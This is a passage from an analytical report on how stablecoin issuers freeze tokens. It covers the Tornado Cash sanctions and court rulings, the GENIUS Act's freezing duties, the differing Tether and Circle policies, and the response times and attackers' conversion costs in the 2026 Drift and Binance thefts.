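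The two studies also disagree about how much ether stayed in the pools, which matters because a mixer can't hide anyone's transactions if its pools are empty. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept falling. Brownworth and colleagues found a rush of withdrawals followed by a recovery during 2023, with average balances above their earlier level in every pool except the one for 100 ether. That comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because it includes the mixer's early days, when the pools were nearly empty. Here too, Cristodaro and colleagues' table supports Brownworth and colleagues' account. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each pool leaves about 148,000 ether in June 2025, down about a quarter from 200,000.

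Far fewer people used Tornado Cash after the sanctions, but it still worked for those who did. Between August 9 and October 1, 2022, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether in the pools, then worth $63 million. That is nearly 100 ether per address, so the remaining users were, on the whole, moving large sums. Some may have been outside the reach of US law and within their rights. But the sanctions seem to have deterred casual users more than people with a lot to hide, and Willett noted in his opinion that they never prevented the North Korean hackers from withdrawing.

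### Why use fell

Circle's freeze can't directly explain a fall in the use of ether. Cristodaro and colleagues found that use of the mixer's pools on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, where people deposited those chains' native coins, collapsed in the same week.

The more likely causes are changes in the services around the program. The main website went offline. Some exchanges began blocking transactions that involved the sanctioned addresses. Infura and Alchemy, two companies that connect wallets and apps to Ethereum, stopped passing on requests to Tornado Cash. Major wallets blocked the mixer's interface or displayed warnings. People could still use the mixer, but each step added trouble and legal risk for ordinary users who only wanted some privacy. Each user who left also gave the others a smaller crowd to hide in, and so less reason to stay.

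The freeze may still have added to the fright. It was quick and very visible, and it showed that honest depositors could lose access to their money. The Defiant reported that demand for USDT rose afterwards, which suggests that some holders were worried about USDC more generally. There is no good way to separate the effect of the freeze from that of the designation, since both came on the same afternoon.

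Stopping Tornado Cash through the money it handled worked completely for USDC but only partly for ether. Circle alone ended the mixer's USDC business in an afternoon, including honest users' business. Many companies acting separately cut its use in ether by about three quarters, and the remaining users didn't need the token that Circle controlled.

### Block producers that left transactions out

The operators who produce blocks might also have stopped the ether. A transaction takes effect only when it gets into a block, and they can leave it out.

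Until September 2022, computers called miners produced Ethereum's blocks. Some miners stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions immediately after the designation, including Ethermine, the mining group that had processed the most of them.

Ethereum then replaced mining with a system that usually splits the work of producing blocks. A builder chooses the transactions and assembles a block, a relay passes it on, and a proposer picks the block that pays best and adds it to the ledger. Several relays promised to filter out sanctioned addresses. According to the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024), 79% of all Ethereum blocks at one point complied with the sanctions.

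*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found, however, that every relay let some sanctioned transactions through, including relays whose operators had promised to block them, although the filtering relays let through far fewer. After the Treasury issued its new list on November 8, 2022, the company Flashbots took two days to update its relay's blacklist.

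Brownworth and colleagues followed twelve large builders, which produced about 79% of blocks. For the first year, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose. In late August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including them. From then until the data end in December, Titan Builder handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through the builders in the study.

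The New York Fed's researchers link this change to a ruling of August 17, 2023, in which a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions. They may be right, but the change could also be a response to the criminal charges that prosecutors in New York announced against Storm and Semenov on August 23. The prospect of prison might well have influenced American builders more than a ruling on the meaning of property. The two events were six days apart, so their effects are hard to separate in weekly data.

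Even with 89% of builders refusing to include them, the transactions got through. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if one block in nine is open to a transaction, the average wait is nine blocks, or a little under two minutes. Brownworth and colleagues cite earlier research that measured delays in seconds. Spiesberger (2026) similarly writes in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* that transactions on Ethereum usually get in eventually, and the main question is how long they take. A long enough delay could ruin an auction bid, but it doesn't stop someone laundering money, who has reasons to wait anyway.

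A token's issuer can stop a payment in that token on its own, as Circle can with USDC, but stopping a payment in ether requires practically every block producer to refuse it, because a single holdout is enough to let it through.

Brownworth and colleagues take the dependence on Titan as a sign that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, because if Titan had also refused Tornado Cash transactions, only small builders would have been left to include them. Money apparently didn't motivate the producers that kept including these transactions, since proposers earned 15 to 23% less from such blocks in priority fees, the extra sums users offer for quick processing. The researchers conclude that the motive was philosophical. That is possible, but some producers may have been outside US jurisdiction or not have bothered to set up a filter.

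### Van Loon and the meaning of property

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in September 2022. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. They lost in a Texas court and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which ruled in their favor on November 26, 2024.

The case depended on the meaning of "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. Judge Don Willett, writing for the court, took property to mean something that a person can own. Ownership involves some control over a thing, above all the right to keep other people away from it. Nobody can change the mixer's pools, delete them or keep anyone out, so nobody can own them and the Treasury cannot block them as property.

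The Treasury argued that its own regulations define property to include contracts and services of any nature. Willett answered that both still have to be things that somebody can own, and that the pools were neither:

- A contract needs at least two parties, and a pool has only the user on one side and software on the other. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer on its owner's behalf. But the owner of a vending machine can restock it or pull the plug, and nobody can do that to the pools.
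- A service involves human effort. The pools are tools that people use when they want to mix their money.

The Treasury also said that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, as an owner profits from a patent. Willett found that any fees came through the relayer registry, a separate contract that can be changed, and that the record didn't show Tornado Cash itself receiving them.

Developers can therefore put a program beyond the reach of this law by permanently giving up control of it, however much harm it goes on to do. Willett acknowledged the problem and said it was for Congress to fix.

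The ruling covers only code that nobody can change. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash could count as an organization, and it didn't question sanctions on the Lazarus Group itself. The reasoning also doesn't protect stablecoin contracts. Circle can rewrite the USDC contract, pause it and exclude people from it, whereas Willett found that nobody had those powers over the pools.

### Delisting, and the case against Roman Storm

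The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. It cited "novel legal and policy issues" (WorldECR, *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge*, 2025) but did not concede that it had been wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he remained deeply concerned about North Korean hacking (Axios, *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list*, 2025). The website and contracts came off the list, but Semenov stayed on it (DeFi Education Fund, *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*).

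According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the Treasury then argued that the delisting made the lawsuit moot. The users objected because, without a judgment, the Treasury could put the mixer back on the list. In April 2025 the Texas court sided with the users, held the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

Prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. These charges do not depend on whether code is property. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two. In September he asked the judge to throw out the conviction.

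Cristodaro and colleagues found no recovery in Tornado Cash use on any of the three blockchains by June 19, 2025, three months after the sanctions ended. But three months is a short time, and Storm's trial was about to start, so people had reason to stay away even without the sanctions. The pools have kept running throughout, and in October 2026 the Binance attacker used Tornado Cash to fund a wallet.

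## When issuers must freeze and when they choose to

Circle and Tether reacted differently to the Tornado Cash sanctions mainly because they saw their legal duties differently. An issuer can have three kinds of grounds for a freeze:

- The law may require it, because a court has ordered the freeze or the Treasury has sanctioned the holder.
- The police may ask for it without an order, in which case the issuer can refuse.
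- The issuer may decide for itself, for example after a theft victim writes in.

A freeze looks the same on the ledger whether a federal warrant required it or the issuer acted on a hunch.

An issuer that freezes only when the law requires it would let many runaway payments continue, because they would be legal. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, has its owner's permission to spend, and the seller does nothing wrong by taking the money.

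### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act of July 2025 is a US federal law on payment stablecoins. According to A&O Shearman's *OCC issues proposed rules to implement the GENIUS Act*, the Act allows only three kinds of company to issue them in the United States: subsidiaries of insured banks, issuers with federal approval and issuers with state approval. It takes effect on January 18, 2027, so it was not in force during the thefts and freezes of 2026.

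The GENIUS Act (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 27*) requires stablecoin issuers to have the technology and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. Issuers must also be able to comply with any "lawful order", and actually comply. The Act defines a lawful order as a final and valid requirement under federal law to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of the issuer's tokens. The order must come from a court or a federal agency acting within its statutory powers, and must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity.

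An issuer can't avoid orders to freeze tokens by leaving the freeze function out of its code. The XRP Ledger lets issuers permanently give up the power to freeze individual holders, but a US issuer that did so would have no obvious way to carry out an order against one of them.

Under this definition, an email from an FBI agent asking for help is not a lawful order, because it doesn't require the issuer to do anything. A request from the Bulgarian police or a seizure notice from the Israeli government isn't one either, because neither arises under US federal law. An issuer can choose to act on any of the three, but this part of the Act doesn't require it to.

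### How the 2026 rules fill in the details

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued its final rule on reserves, redemption, audits and supervision in October 2026. But *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the agency left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury. In a follow-up proposal, the OCC (2026) would simply require its issuers to obey the Treasury's rules on those subjects.

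The Treasury's rules matter most for freezes. Its anti-money-laundering bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and its sanctions bureau, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), proposed them in April 2026. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) would apply both freezing duties to the secondary market as well as to the issuer's own customers. Issuers have few customers, mostly large institutions, and FinCEN believes that most crime involving stablecoins happens in the secondary market.

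Issuers would have to be able to freeze, but the proposal would not require them to block anything unless some other law, rule or order did. They would not have to judge for themselves whether a transaction broke the law. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that they would not have to report suspicious transactions on the secondary market. Suppose Bob, who has no account with Circle, runs a small investment fraud in USDC. Circle would not have to look for him, but it would have to be ready to freeze his address when a warrant arrived.

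Sanctions rules are stricter. OFAC can penalize a company for dealing with a sanctioned person even if the company had no reason to know it was doing so, a standard called strict liability. The proposal would also require issuers to identify and block sanctioned people's tokens on the secondary market when the issuer has control of them, including through its smart contract. This duty would cover any address a sanctioned person uses, not just those on a published list. If Bob were under sanctions and opened a new address, the USDC there would be off-limits too. A cautious issuer would therefore sometimes freeze tokens on suspicion, which makes it harder to separate legal duty from the issuer's own judgment.

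Orders can also demand more than a freeze. FinCEN and OFAC write that federal courts, "with some regularity," order issuers to burn tokens and reissue the same number to a government-controlled wallet. The proposal would require issuers to be able to do this. Tether already can, but Circle would probably have to add a function for it. The bureaus accept that an issuer can take tokens out of circulation by different methods, so issuers would have some choice in how they comply.

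### Tether's position as a foreign issuer

Tether is based in El Salvador. Covington's *The GENIUS Act* (2025) lists the conditions under which a foreign company may issue payment stablecoins in the United States. The Treasury must find that the company's home country regulates stablecoins comparably, and the company must register with the OCC and keep reserves at US financial institutions. If the Treasury finds that the company has not complied with a lawful order, it must publish that finding.

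The Act makes publication a more serious penalty by also restricting what exchanges can sell. The only payment stablecoins they may offer people in the United States are those from permitted issuers or from foreign issuers that meet the Act's requirements. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* that in August 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would extend liability under the Act to exchanges. A foreign issuer that ignored an American court could therefore lose its American buyers. It could still issue tokens on Tron to people elsewhere, so the strength of the threat depends on how much the issuer wants US buyers.

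Unlike the GENIUS Act, the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation doesn't explicitly require issuers to have freezing technology. Its stablecoin provisions, which have applied since June 2024, require the issuer of a single-currency token to be an authorized bank or e-money institution. They also give every holder a right to redeem at face value, which Circle's US terms give only to account holders. European issuers must still freeze the funds of people under EU sanctions, but that duty comes from the sanctions regulations, which bind all EU companies.

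### What Tether and Circle say they will do

Tether's terms give it broad discretion to freeze tokens on any of the three grounds. AMLBot quotes the terms as allowing a freeze when the law requires one or when Tether, "in its sole discretion, determines it is prudent to do so."

Tether works mostly with the police. It cooperates with more than 275 agencies in 59 jurisdictions, and when it had blocked just over 5,000 wallets, it said it had coordinated more than 2,800 of those freezes with US agencies. Tether's policy is to require a "proper legal process" for police requests, but it doesn't always wait for one. In July 2025, after an exchange customer reported a hack, Tether froze $85,877 in the victim's wallet without a court order.

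Circle's Stablecoin Access Denial Policy is narrower. According to AMLBot's summary, Circle blocks an address only to protect the security or integrity of the network, or to comply with a law, regulation or court order. Circle also promises to publish the addresses it has frozen and the amounts in them.

This promise is weaker than it looks because Circle's terms still give it broader discretion than it says it will use. The policy is also ambiguous. Its example of a security problem is a stolen key for creating USDC, which would threaten the token itself, but AMLBot lists hacks and exploits in general among Circle's reasons for a freeze. If a theft from another company's protocol counts as a threat to the network, Circle can act at once. Otherwise it has to wait for an order.

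Even older freezes can be hard to classify as required or voluntary. In July 2020 Centre, which then ran USDC, froze an address holding $100,000 after a request from law enforcement. Centre said its board of managers had to approve such freezes and could reverse them when the legal obligation ended.

### Counting freezes without knowing the reasons

AMLBot counted freezes on Ethereum and Tron from 2023 to October 7, 2025. *Onchain enforcement* (Monteoliva, 2025), published two months later for Range, which sells compliance software, gives figures that seem to support a different conclusion about Circle.

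| | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| AMLBot: frozen addresses | 7,268 | 372 |
| AMLBot: value frozen | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Monteoliva: "proactive" freezes | 7,021 | 548 |
| Monteoliva: frozen addresses on OFAC's list | 16 | 16 |
| Monteoliva: "proactive" share | 99.8% | 97.2% |

By AMLBot's figures, Tether froze about 20 times as many addresses as Circle and 30 times as much money. (AMLBot gives the ratio as 30 for both, but its address counts don't support that.) USDT's supply is only about two and a half times that of USDC, so size explains little of the gap. Tron explains more of it, since $1.75 billion of the frozen USDT was on that network. On Ethereum alone, Tether had frozen 14 times as much money as Circle.

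AMLBot concludes that Tether freezes funds on its own initiative and Circle does so on orders. It points out that USDT freezes happen steadily, while USDC freezes come in rare, large bursts, as they would if Circle were carrying out court orders in batches. Monteoliva, however, classifies 97% of Circle's freezes as proactive.

Most of the contradiction seems to come from how Range defines "proactive". Circle's 548 proactive freezes are 97.2% of a total of 564, and the other 16 are on OFAC's list. Range therefore seems to call a freeze proactive whenever the address is not on that list, even if Circle froze it to obey a federal seizure warrant.

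AMLBot makes the opposite assumption, that Circle follows its stated policy, and interprets the spikes on that basis. But Circle could also produce a spike by freezing a group of hackers' addresses on its own initiative. Determining which freezes were ordered would require matching each one to any order behind it, and the ledger doesn't contain the orders. The data do show that Circle freezes much less than Tether and that published sanctions lists account for very few of either company's freezes.

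Range's numbers also need some caution. Monteoliva writes elsewhere in the analysis that Circle has frozen over 2,700 addresses on Ethereum, which can't be right if the total is 564. He also reports that more than 6,000 of the roughly 8,000 frozen addresses across all issuers were empty when frozen. If that is roughly correct, the number of frozen addresses is a poor measure of how much money issuers stop.

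He also found that Tether and Circle had each failed to freeze at least 55 addresses on OFAC's list, so even the clearest legal duty hadn't led them to freeze every listed address. Some of those addresses may have held none of the issuer's tokens, but an issuer can freeze an empty address just as easily.

Monteoliva also cites zeroShadow, a firm that traces stolen crypto and works with Range. According to zeroShadow, police generally avoid asking Circle for temporary freezes because Circle is reluctant to reissue tokens, so the victim gains nothing. Circle's low total may therefore partly reflect a lack of requests.

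Freezes in 2026 have made both sets of totals out of date. BlockSec counted $1.26 billion in USDT freezes for 2025 alone, at 4,163 addresses. In February 2026 Tether put its running total at about $4.2 billion, and two Iran-linked freezes in April and July raised it to at least $4.7 billion. The Binance theft in October led to the largest freezes of the year. Circle froze $823 million in that case, more than seven times the total that AMLBot had found for Circle up to October 2025. Because these totals depend so much on a few large events, an issuer's record over three quiet years is weak evidence of what it will do in an emergency.

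### The Drift theft and the case for waiting

On April 1, 2026, thieves took $285 million from Drift Protocol, a DeFi trading protocol on Solana. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), a report by a blockchain investigation company, describes how they did it:

1. Over several months, people working for North Korea met Drift employees in person and gained their trust.
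2. In late March, the attackers got members of Drift's security council, the group whose signatures controlled the protocol, to sign transactions in advance. A Solana feature kept the signatures valid indefinitely, where ordinary ones expire in about 90 seconds.
3. They also invented a token and traded it back and forth to give it an apparent price, so that Drift's software accepted it as collateral.
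4. On April 1 they submitted the signed transactions. Thirty-one withdrawals drained the protocol in about 12 minutes.
5. They converted the stolen tokens into USDC, moved most of the money across a bridge to Ethereum within hours and swapped it for ether.

The last step was a strange risk, since Circle could have frozen the USDC. The thieves may have chosen USDC because it is easy to trade in bulk, or because they expected Circle to wait for a legal order before freezing it. The money got through, and although the ether still hadn't moved by the end of April, ether has no issuer that could freeze it.

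Critics and plaintiffs who have sued Circle blame the company for not freezing the stolen money. They have a good argument on the facts, because Circle's terms allowed it to block addresses linked to illegal activity and the money was in USDC for part of the time. Court orders rarely arrive within hours, so an issuer that always waits for one will nearly always be too late in a theft like this.

Circle's published policy supports the opposite answer, that it should freeze funds when legally required and not in response to public anger. The withdrawals from Drift carried genuine signatures from people with the authority to give them, so Circle would have had to take somebody's word that they were a theft. The claim would have been easy to believe in this case, because an entire protocol was drained in minutes. But an issuer that freezes on a victim's word will get many more such requests,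 including some from liars and from people on one side of a business dispute. If it gets one wrong, the holder may sue, as a Texas firm did after Tether froze $44.7 million at the request of the Bulgarian police.

A freeze might also have caught only part of the money, because the thieves could have opened other token accounts on Solana.

Sanctions law weakens the argument for waiting. TRM attributes the theft to a North Korean group, although it was still investigating which one. If the thieves worked for the North Korean state, US sanctions arguably covered the USDC from the moment they held it, whether or not their addresses were on any list. Circle could hardly have known this on the afternoon of April 1, but under strict liability that isn't necessarily a defense. Waiting for an order is therefore legally riskier than it appears. A temporary hold of a day or two would have given Drift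 time to seek an order without committing Circle to an open-ended freeze.

### Tether, Iran and the case for discretion

In April 2026 Tether froze more than $344 million at two Tron addresses. Coin Insider's *Tether Freezes $344M at US Request* reports that OFAC had linked the addresses to Iran's central bank, the Revolutionary Guards' Quds Force and Hezbollah. Unchained's *US Treasury Freezes More Than $130 Million in Iran-Linked Crypto Wallets* reports that Tether cooperated with OFAC again in July, on four Tron addresses that held about $131 million.

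Tether had followed the sanctions list by choice since December 2023, and in 2026 it froze about $475 million as a result. These freezes are a decent argument for giving an issuer wide discretion.

The April freeze also came very late. The two addresses had received about $370 million in nearly 1,000 deposits since March 2021, all visible on a public ledger. Tether was still able to freeze most of the money only because the owners had barely moved it in five years.

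U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Releases PSI Report Detailing how Lutnick-Linked Crypto Firm Tether Props Up* (2026) reports that Democratic investigators on a Senate subcommittee studied 846 wallets that authorities had sanctioned or tried to seize because of links to Iran and its allies. Shah (2026), in *Tether USDT aids Iran funding, Senate report says*, identifies those authorities as Israel and the United States. The investigators found that 84% of the wallets had dealt entirely or almost entirely in USDT. They say Tether did not consistently freeze wallets that counter-terrorism agencies had named before 2024, and still fails to block clearly illicit ones on its own initiative.

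The 84% figure may overstate USDT's share of Iran's crypto dealings because the sample contains only wallets that governments chose to pursue, and governments have more reason to pursue wallets whose contents somebody can freeze. This bias does less to explain the investigators' finding that Hamas and other groups moved from bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze, to USDT. The groups probably would not have switched if they had expected Tether to freeze their funds.

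In June 2023, for example, Israel published a seizure notice for 39 addresses linked to Tawfiq al-Law, whom the US Treasury sanctioned in March 2024 for supporting Hezbollah. EconoTimes' *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows* (2026) reports that Tether froze only five of the addresses before March 2024 and the other 34 that month. The investigators calculated that more than $34.6 million had left the wallets since the notice became public.

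Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, replied in October 2026 that since 2023 Tether had frozen addresses an average of four weeks before the US or Israel formally designated them. Nobody outside the company has verified his figures. Even if the average is correct, Tether could have frozen most addresses a month early and still been nine months late with al-Law.

The GENIUS Act's rule on lawful orders wouldn't have required Tether to act on the June 2023 notice, because the notice was Israeli. Tether's own terms would have allowed a freeze as soon as Tether thought one prudent, and the Senate investigators object that it was completely free to act but didn't. Critics in the Drift case criticize Circle for waiting until it had a legal duty to freeze.

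When an issuer has discretion over freezes, it also matters who influences the company. Blumenthal points out that Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ran until recently and his children now control, owns 5% of Tether. He fears the stake has made the administration lenient with Tether. Blumenthal is a political opponent of the administration, and the stake doesn't prove that anyone received special treatment. But when an issuer freezes at its own discretion, outsiders have no standard for checking its decisions not to freeze.

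### Payments that cause harm but break no law

Neither company wrote its policy for payments that are harmful but legal. One example is the agent that spends 1,800 USDC an hour on quotes it can't read. The GENIUS Act would require Circle to have the means to stop these payments but wouldn't require it to use them. Circle's policy wouldn't apply either, because the USDC network is working properly and no law or court requires a freeze. Circle's terms are broader, but they cover only illegal activity and breaches of the terms, and an accidental malfunction may well be neither.

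If the agent paid in USDT, Tether could decide that a freeze was prudent. There is a rough precedent from July 2025, when Tether froze a hacked exchange customer's own wallet to protect the money in it. Most of the objections to discretion don't apply when the owner of the money asks for the freeze, because nobody else loses access to anything. The owner would still have to prove ownership, and a signature from the private key wouldn't be enough because the agent has the key too.

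Cases are harder when an agent's owner is content but other people suffer. Suppose thousands of agents, all acting within their owners' instructions, bid up the price of a scarce medical supply. Each purchase is legal, but hospitals can't get what they need. Circle's policy gives it no reason to intervene. Tether's terms would allow it to, but then a private company would be deciding, with no published threshold, which lawful purchases people could make. That seems a poor way to ration medical supplies, even if the company made the right decision.

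Congress could create a legal duty to freeze in such cases without rewriting the GENIUS Act. A lawful order can come from any federal agency acting within its statutory powers, so if Congress gave an agency the power to halt dangerous automated payments, permitted issuers would have to obey its orders. Each order would still have to identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity. That is easy for one company's agent at one address but much harder for thousands of agents that can open new addresses faster than an official can list them.

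## How fast issuers act: the October 2026 Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, in the largest crypto theft on record. More than half was in tokens that an issuer could freeze. Tether and Circle started freezing tokens within an hour of the first withdrawal, without waiting for a court order. The case is a good test of how fast issuers can act when they want to, because the theft was huge and obvious, and the ledger records when the tokens moved and when they stopped moving.

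### Four stages of delay

A freeze takes effect as soon as it gets into a block, so nearly all of the delay comes from people. It has four stages:

1. Someone notices that money is leaving when it shouldn't be.
2. Someone identifies the addresses where the tokens are now, which may be several transfers away from the victim.
3. The issuer decides whether the report is true and whether it has grounds to act.
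4. The issuer executes the freeze by signing a transaction and getting it into a block.

The issuer controls only the last two stages. If a thief moves the tokens while the issuer is still deciding, somebody has to repeat the second stage and find them again.

### The night of October 29

Binance traced the break-in to an employee's computer. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarizes the exchange's own report. According to that report, on October 20 the attackers used the computer and Binance's internal AI tool to gain control over two wallet engineers. Nine days later they reached the system that signs withdrawals. Binance's investigation did not establish that an AI model had planned or carried out the theft on its own.

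The attackers controlled the signing system, so the withdrawals carried valid signatures and every blockchain processed them as normal. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* reports withdrawals on ten blockchains. Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes.

The freeze times in the timeline below are TRM's, as given in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The times for the first alarm and the public statements are Chowdhary's, converted from New York time.

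| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 | Money starts leaving Binance's hot wallets | 0 |
| 20:24 | Main sweep | 19 |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security group SEAL, contacts Tether | 33 |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT at the attackers' main receiving address | 56 |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC | 59 |
| 21:15 | Binance publicly acknowledges a possible security issue | 70 |
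| 21:18 | Circle's chief executive announces its freeze | 73 |
| 21:25 | Tether's chief executive announces freezes of more than $1.5 billion | 80 |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD | 116 |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 | 125 |
| 00:08 | Arbitrum's Security Council takes about $30 million from an attacker's address | 243 |

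### Why the published delays differ

Published accounts variously put Tether's delay at 30 minutes, 37 minutes or nearly an hour. They mostly agree on the events but start the clock at different moments:

- From the first withdrawals at 20:05, Tether took 56 minutes.
- TRM counts 37 minutes from the main sweep, which puts the sweep at 20:24.
- From Monahan's message at 20:38, Tether took 23 minutes.

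*Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes. If the half hour began with Monahan's message, it ended at 21:08, which fits an announcement at 21:25. The half hour could also be the time Tether needed to work through several addresses after its first freeze.

*The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), by the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis, reports that the money started to leave at around 20:20 and that the freezes had started by 21:14. Both times are later than the others but don't contradict them. Chainalysis may have counted from the main sweep, and a first freeze at 21:01 is consistent with "by" 21:14.

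According to EconoTimes, TRM's Ari Redbord said the two issuers blocked about $2.4 billion in roughly the first hour. That claim also depends on when the hour starts. The two big freezes had stopped about $1.8 billion an hour after the first withdrawals, and the chief executives had announced freezes of at least $2.3 billion an hour after the main sweep.

The 56 minutes are the best measure of how well a freeze works in an emergency, because the attackers could move USDT throughout. To judge how quickly Tether itself acts, the 23 minutes are more useful.

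### Where the minutes went

Noticing the theft seems to have taken the longest. Monahan contacted Tether 33 minutes after the first withdrawals, and the other three stages together took 23 minutes. But Weeks and Kharif write that requests from Binance and the US government prompted the freezes, and one of those requests may have arrived before Monahan's message. If so, people noticed the theft sooner than this timing implies, and Tether took longer to decide.

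An outsider raised one of the first alarms, and Binance made its first public statement 14 minutes after Tether's first freeze. An issuer that waited for the victim's public confirmation would have acted at least 14 minutes later than Tether did.

The addresses were unusually easy to identify. The attackers had collected 971.1 million USDT at one address, about 55% of all the USDT that Tether froze that night. Anyone could see where the money had gone by looking up Binance's best-known addresses on the ledger.

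Freezing the funds carried some risk, because exchanges routinely move very large sums between their own addresses. If this had been routine maintenance, Tether would have locked up nearly a billion dollars belonging to the biggest exchange. But Tether can lift a freeze, so a false alarm would probably have delayed Binance by a few hours, while missing a real theft would have lost the whole sum. An issuer in that position can reasonably freeze first, as long as it checks afterwards.

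Neither issuer could be sure that night that sanctions law applied. The FBI didn't attribute the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, until November 3 (Reiner, 2026, *FBI: North Korea behind $6bn Binance hack*), and North Korea's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement. The freezes therefore count as ones made at the request of authorities or victims, and either issuer could have refused. Circle said it had coordinated with law enforcement. It hadn't frozen the money from the Drift theft in April. According to Weeks and Kharif, until recently it acted only after a court order.

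Execution can't have taken long. Even with its several signatures, Tether finished three minutes before Circle.

Weeks and Kharif call the 23-minute response unusually quick, and nearly everything favored speed. The sum was enormous, the victim was famous, the tokens sat in a few places, and the US government was asking for action. Tether took about nine months to freeze most of the al-Law addresses, even though Israel had published a list of them. The difference must lie almost entirely in the decision to freeze, because the code was the same and the addresses were already known.

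### What the attackers paid for speed

The attackers knew that issuers could freeze their stablecoins. According to Chainalysis, they moved $500 million in stablecoins to an address set aside for swapping and exchanged $325 million of it for $285 million of ether in nearly 20 minutes. Ten minutes later they sent the remaining $175 million to other addresses, probably to stay ahead of a freeze.

They lost $40 million of the $325 million they swapped, a conversion discount of about 12.3%. The conversion discount is the share of value a holder gives up to turn freezable tokens into something else at once.

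A different calculation using TRM's figures gives nearly the same discount. Novaknown reports that the attackers received about 122,300 ether for about 325 million USDT, which is roughly $2,657 per ether, when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350. At market prices the ether was worth $281 million to $287 million, so the discount was between 11.6% and 13.4%.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the risk of waiting. Suppose a thief holds V dollars of freezable tokens. Let d be the discount for converting them now, and let p be the chance that the issuer freezes them before the thief can sell them at full price.

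- Converting now yields V × (1 − d).
- Waiting yields V × (1 − p) on average.

Converting is better whenever p is greater than d, so a thief who cares only about the average outcome should accept a 12.3% discount if the chance of being frozen first is above 12.3%. At a 50% chance, waiting would have been worth $162.5 million on average, compared with $285 million from selling at once.

In hindsight, the chance of a freeze was far above 12%. Tether froze roughly 70% of the stolen USDT, so the attackers would have kept more by selling it all even at a 60% discount. The 12% discount was therefore the price of getting that much ether from the market in 20 minutes, not a measure of how much the attackers feared a freeze.

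They may have stopped at $325 million because the price was getting worse. The 12.3% is an average over many trades, and the later ones probably cost more than the early ones because each purchase uses up the cheapest ether on offer. They may also have thought others had noticed the address.

Tether froze 971.1 million USDT at 21:01. At the swap's average pace of about $16 million a minute, the attackers would have needed another hour to convert those tokens, assuming the market could have absorbed them. Each minute of delay could therefore have cost Binance millions of dollars. Ripple froze the attackers' RLUSD an hour after Tether acted, and by then they had sold 48 million, leaving 40.5 million to freeze.

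### Who gained from the rushed trades

Bitquery examined the attackers' trades one by one, including trades beyond the $325 million swap, and estimated that they lost about $119 million on bad prices. Another data company, Arkham, counted $911 million swapped into ether and TRX, Tron's native coin, according to Whale Alert's *Arkham says Binance hack caused $6.01 billion in losses* (2026). If Bitquery's estimate covers about the same trades, the average discount was 13%, close to the discount on the best-documented swap.

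Novaknown gives Bitquery's breakdown of who received the money:

| Recipients | Gain | Share of the attackers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage traders and bots | $59.9 million | 50% |
| Block builders and validators | $29.5 million | 25% |
| Liquidity providers | $20.2 million | 17% |
| Firms that filled the orders | $6.7 million | 6% |

The remaining $2.7 million or so is not assigned to any group.

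Arbitrage traders gained the most because the attackers' purchases pushed prices out of line. The Straits Times' *Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders* (2026) describes sharp price gaps in ether, TRX and other tokens. When ether costs $2,600 in one pool and $2,330 elsewhere, a bot can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one within seconds. Many bots detect the same gap, so they compete by paying builders and validators, the operators who produce blocks, to put their trades first. Builders and validators collected a quarter of the total this way. Liquidity providers deposit tokens in a trading pool and earn a fee on each trade.

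The firms that took the attackers' orders kept little, which suggests they didn't charge much extra for accepting tokens that Tether might freeze. Perhaps they didn't know where the USDT came from, trusted Tether not to freeze tokens that had passed to a buyer, or planned to sell the USDT within minutes.

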